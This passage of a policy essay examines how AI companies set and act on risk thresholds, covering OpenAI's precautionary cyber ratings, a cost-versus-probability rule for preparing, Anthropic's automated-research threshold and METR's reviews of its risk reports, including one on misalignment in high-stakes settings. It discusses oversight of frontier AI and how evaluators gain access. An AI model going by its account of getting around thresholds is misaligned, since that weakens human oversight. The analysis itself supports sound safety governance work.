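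OpenAI has used the cautious rule at both levels. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High without definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. The model's system card, which covers its tests and safeguards, describes this as a precaution. On 7 August, Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026) that the company couldn't rule out the Critical level. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stronger controls. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level, as *Path to Astra* (2026) recounts, so it had gained 25 days by acting before it was certain.

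The cautious rule works only if the company keeps improving its tests. If the standard error in the example doubled to 6 points, the company would have to act another four months earlier. With a useless test, it could never rule anything out, so it would have to take precautions permanently or ignore its own rule. This is already a practical problem. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity blogger's commentary on the company's report, Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated. Anthropic still rated the risk "low", but with less conviction than before.

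### How likely does the danger have to be?

The choice between the two rules depends on the cost of acting too early and the cost of acting too late. Let C be the cost of preparing, L the loss that preparation would avoid, and p the chance of the danger. Preparing costs C for certain. Not preparing costs p × L on average. It is therefore worth preparing when

p × L > C, or p > C/L.

If preparing costs 1 and would avoid a loss of 20, a company should act once the danger is more than 5% likely. At exactly 5% it breaks even. Over twenty such decisions, it would spend 20 on preparations and, on average, avoid one loss of 20. The other nineteen alarms would be false, but that wouldn't show that the rule was wrong.

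In this rule, L is only the avoidable part of the loss. If better security would prevent half of a loss of 20, L is 10 and the company should wait until the danger is 10% likely. Repeated false alarms can also reduce L. If staff have become so used to them that they carry out only a quarter of the precautions, L is 5 and the threshold rises to 20%.

Different precautions need different thresholds, as these invented figures show:

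| Precaution | Cost | Avoidable loss | Act when the danger is more than |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Run extra tests | 0.1 | 5 | 2% likely |
| Tighten security | 1 | 20 | 5% likely |
| Pause training for six months | 10 | 25 | 40% likely |

Waiting for 95% certainty makes sense only if the precaution would be almost as bad as the disaster. People also don't need a single alarm to settle every decision, since they can start with measures that demand little and add more demanding ones as the danger becomes more likely.

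People can agree to act while disagreeing about the danger. In the Institute's study, someone in the concerned group who puts the risk at 20% should support any measure that avoids a loss more than five times its cost, while for a sceptic at 0.12% the loss must be more than about 830 times the cost. If a cheap measure would reduce the chance of human extinction, both might accept it, but they would still disagree about a pause, which costs far more.

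Whether a low threshold has been crossed also depends less on whose forecast one believes. According to Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours, Buck Shlegeris now gives about a one in three chance that AI companies will build superintelligence within a year. A reader who thinks there is only a one in six chance that he's right, and otherwise puts the chance at zero, still arrives at 5.6%.

### Sixteen employees

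Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a good test case because outsiders have followed it closely. In its February 2026 risk report, the company argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It had to show that the model couldn't replace an entry-level researcher. The model had already saturated most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

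METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) criticizes that argument in detail. The most important question in the survey was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had thought the chance was 40%, Anthropic would have recorded 16 reassuring answers. A company can't use a survey like this to find out whether a danger is more than 5% likely, which is the kind of thing it needs to know before deciding not to prepare.

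Five employees initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them individually and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never answered the question directly, so METR objected that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR had no particular reason to think the company had put strong pressure on the others, though it had seen only summaries of the conversations. METR also pointed out that employees could tell the survey's purpose from its title and opening, which could have encouraged them to say the model did not meet the threshold.

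METR's broader objection was that AI could greatly speed up research without replacing researchers, for example by writing all the code, running every experiment and analysing the results while people still chose the direction. The February argument didn't cover that danger.

METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, based on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because people had used the model for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. Outside evidence like this is available only after a release, so it won't help with a model that a company does not release. METR recommended a larger survey that would let employees give very low probabilities, and measures that might change earlier, such as the efficiency of new training methods.

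### Two years of progress in one

Anthropic's July policy has a threshold that covers partial automation. As Cotra summarises it, Anthropic crosses the line when two things are true:

- It observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as at the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research.
- The speed-up is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

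The words "expects" and "plausibly" make this rule cautious, because it can apply before Anthropic has proved that AI doubled the pace or measured a full year at the new rate. But when Anthropic said in August that the speed-up was still below a factor of 2, it wrote as though only the measured factor mattered. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the same report acknowledged early signs of acceleration and said that AI wrote a "large majority" of the company's new production code.

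METR reached a different view in November, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's "early warning threshold". The two judgements are consistent, because an early warning is useful when it comes while the danger is still low.

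The next day Cotra, who works at METR but didn't work on the assessment or see the unredacted version, went further. She thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed the line already. METR's measurement alone doesn't settle this, since its confidence interval implies a chance of between a third and a little over a half that the true speed-up is above 2. But her reading is the better one, because METR also had redacted evidence and the policy refers to what Anthropic expects as well as what it observes.

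The policy can also be read differently. If AI alone had to double the pace, Anthropic would not reach the threshold, because AI's share of the speed-up multiplies the pace by only about 1.6. The baseline matters too, because the policy refers to the fastest earlier rate, and the period METR used may have been unusually slow. A company that wanted to avoid reaching the threshold could make either argument, so it's better for the policy to settle both points in advance.

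With measurements this uncertain, the company would have had a 5% chance of being past the line when its estimate was only about 1.5. Even starting precautions at that point may be too late. According to Rodriguez, Anthropic plans to have its main precautions ready by the time it reaches the line, including security strong enough to stop the world's best-resourced hackers. It should therefore estimate the chance of crossing the line before those precautions are ready, and start work on them when that chance passes 5%.

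Cotra's reasoning also implies that a doubling is a late signal, because research labour would have to multiply several times over first. Suppose computing power and better methods each used to provide half of AI progress. If computing power keeps growing at its old rate, better methods have to arrive three times as fast for the total to double (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). She also assumes that researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding new methods, so tripling the rate by adding labour alone takes 3² = 9 times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty, she gives a range of 4 to 9 for the start of the speed-up. She thinks the figure may now be about 10, because researchers use up the easy ideas faster.

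On the same assumptions, a total speed-up of 1.3 requires only about 2.6 times as much labour. A threshold of 1.3 would give much more warning, but it would also cause more false alarms, since a small change in the slope can take a year to distinguish from noise. The company could take modest precautions at 1.3 and reserve more burdensome ones for 2.

### What Anthropic said next

Anthropic addressed whether it had met the threshold in its documents for investors. KJZZ's *AI giant Anthropic files for an IPO that could break records* (2026) reports that the company published its prospectus on 26 October, for a listing that could value it at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. In early November, Cotra quoted Anthropic's statement that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Rodriguez then reported that Anthropic said in its latest filing that it had crossed the threshold, based on both the current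 pace and what it expected from its next models. It hadn't announced any action in response and said only that it was evaluating the implications.

US law punishes companies for misleading investors or hiding serious risks, so the admission is more credible than an ordinary announcement. It also ended the argument about whether the signal had appeared. Anthropic, METR's reviewers and outside commentators now broadly agree that AI is speeding up the company's research by a large factor. At least among people who follow the subject, this agreement is common knowledge, which is what a fire alarm is supposed to create.

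But the public still didn't know what would happen next. The report Sam McCandlish had promised was also meant to cover where the company stands against its policy and announce new safety and security measures, according to his statement in ETV Bharat. A better policy would have listed those measures beforehand, with dates, so that nobody had to wait for the company to decide how to respond to its own alarm.

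### Who measures, and who sees the evidence?

Anthropic measures its own progress, decides whether it has crossed the line and chooses what to publish. McCandlish is also the company's responsible scaling officer, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes. Outsiders can check this work only on terms the company accepts, and those terms have changed from one METR review to the next:

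| Review | What METR saw | Anthropic's power over the text | What Anthropic removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May, on automated research | An unpublished supplement and answers to questions | Could veto or redact | Nothing |
| October, on misalignment | The internal risk report only | Could veto or redact | Nothing |
| November, on the speed of research | 11 weeks of internal data and about 15 interviews | Could redact, but METR could disclose this | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

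METR could publish less as it saw more. Even in November, according to METR's account, which Zvi quotes, interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics and Anthropic withheld a small amount of relevant information. The two employees who helped METR most were, in METR's view, the people at Anthropic who knew most about measuring the speed-up. METR could hardly have done the work without them, but it also relied on them to explain what the data meant.

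Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, under the older kind of arrangement. They had agreed to it before Anthropic announced its plans for independent evaluators, and expected different terms in future.

The best argument for embedding evaluators in a company is that they can object while there is still time. METR's finding about the July models came out on 5 November, nearly four months after the date it referred to. If Anthropic was progressing twice as fast as before, that delay covered more than seven months of progress at the old pace. Embedded evaluators could have disputed the August claim before Anthropic published it.

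An evaluator can announce that a company has crossed a line without publishing the trade secrets behind that judgement. In November, METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions but not most of the evidence for them. Such an announcement is enough for an alarm if people trust the evaluator. People who don't would need someone else to see the evidence, which is why Zvi supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

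Evaluators embedded with a company's staff for months may come to share their assumptions, and may hesitate to publish something that could end their access. The company can also withdraw its permission. An evaluator with a legal right to enter and a duty to report would be in a much stronger position.

### Do the commitments hold?

In February 2026 Anthropic weakened the most demanding promise in its safety policy, which was to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

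There is a reasonable case for the change, because if one company pauses and its rivals don't, the world may get the same AI a few months later from someone less careful. But if every company adopts the same condition, the promise binds at most one of them at a time, since at most one can have a significant lead over all the others. In a close race it binds none of them, and that is when companies have the least time for safety work. A promise to pause if the main rivals also pause would avoid this problem, provided that each company could check what the others were doing.

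In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi predicts that a company whose model crosses a threshold in a seemingly harmless way will change the threshold or find a reason to ignore it. He also expects companies to take precautions with an obviously dangerous model that hasn't technically crossed one. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 give some support to the second prediction. Zvi wants companies to honour thresholds even when they think a crossing shouldn't count.

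Companies need a way to correct a badly chosen threshold. METR's criticism of the February report shows that a threshold can miss a danger, and counting partial automation was an improvement. But a company that rewrites a threshold after reaching it will struggle to persuade anyone that it is correcting a mistake. It could avoid this problem by carrying out the promised precautions first, and changing the threshold only for later models, after an outside evaluator has published an opinion on the change.
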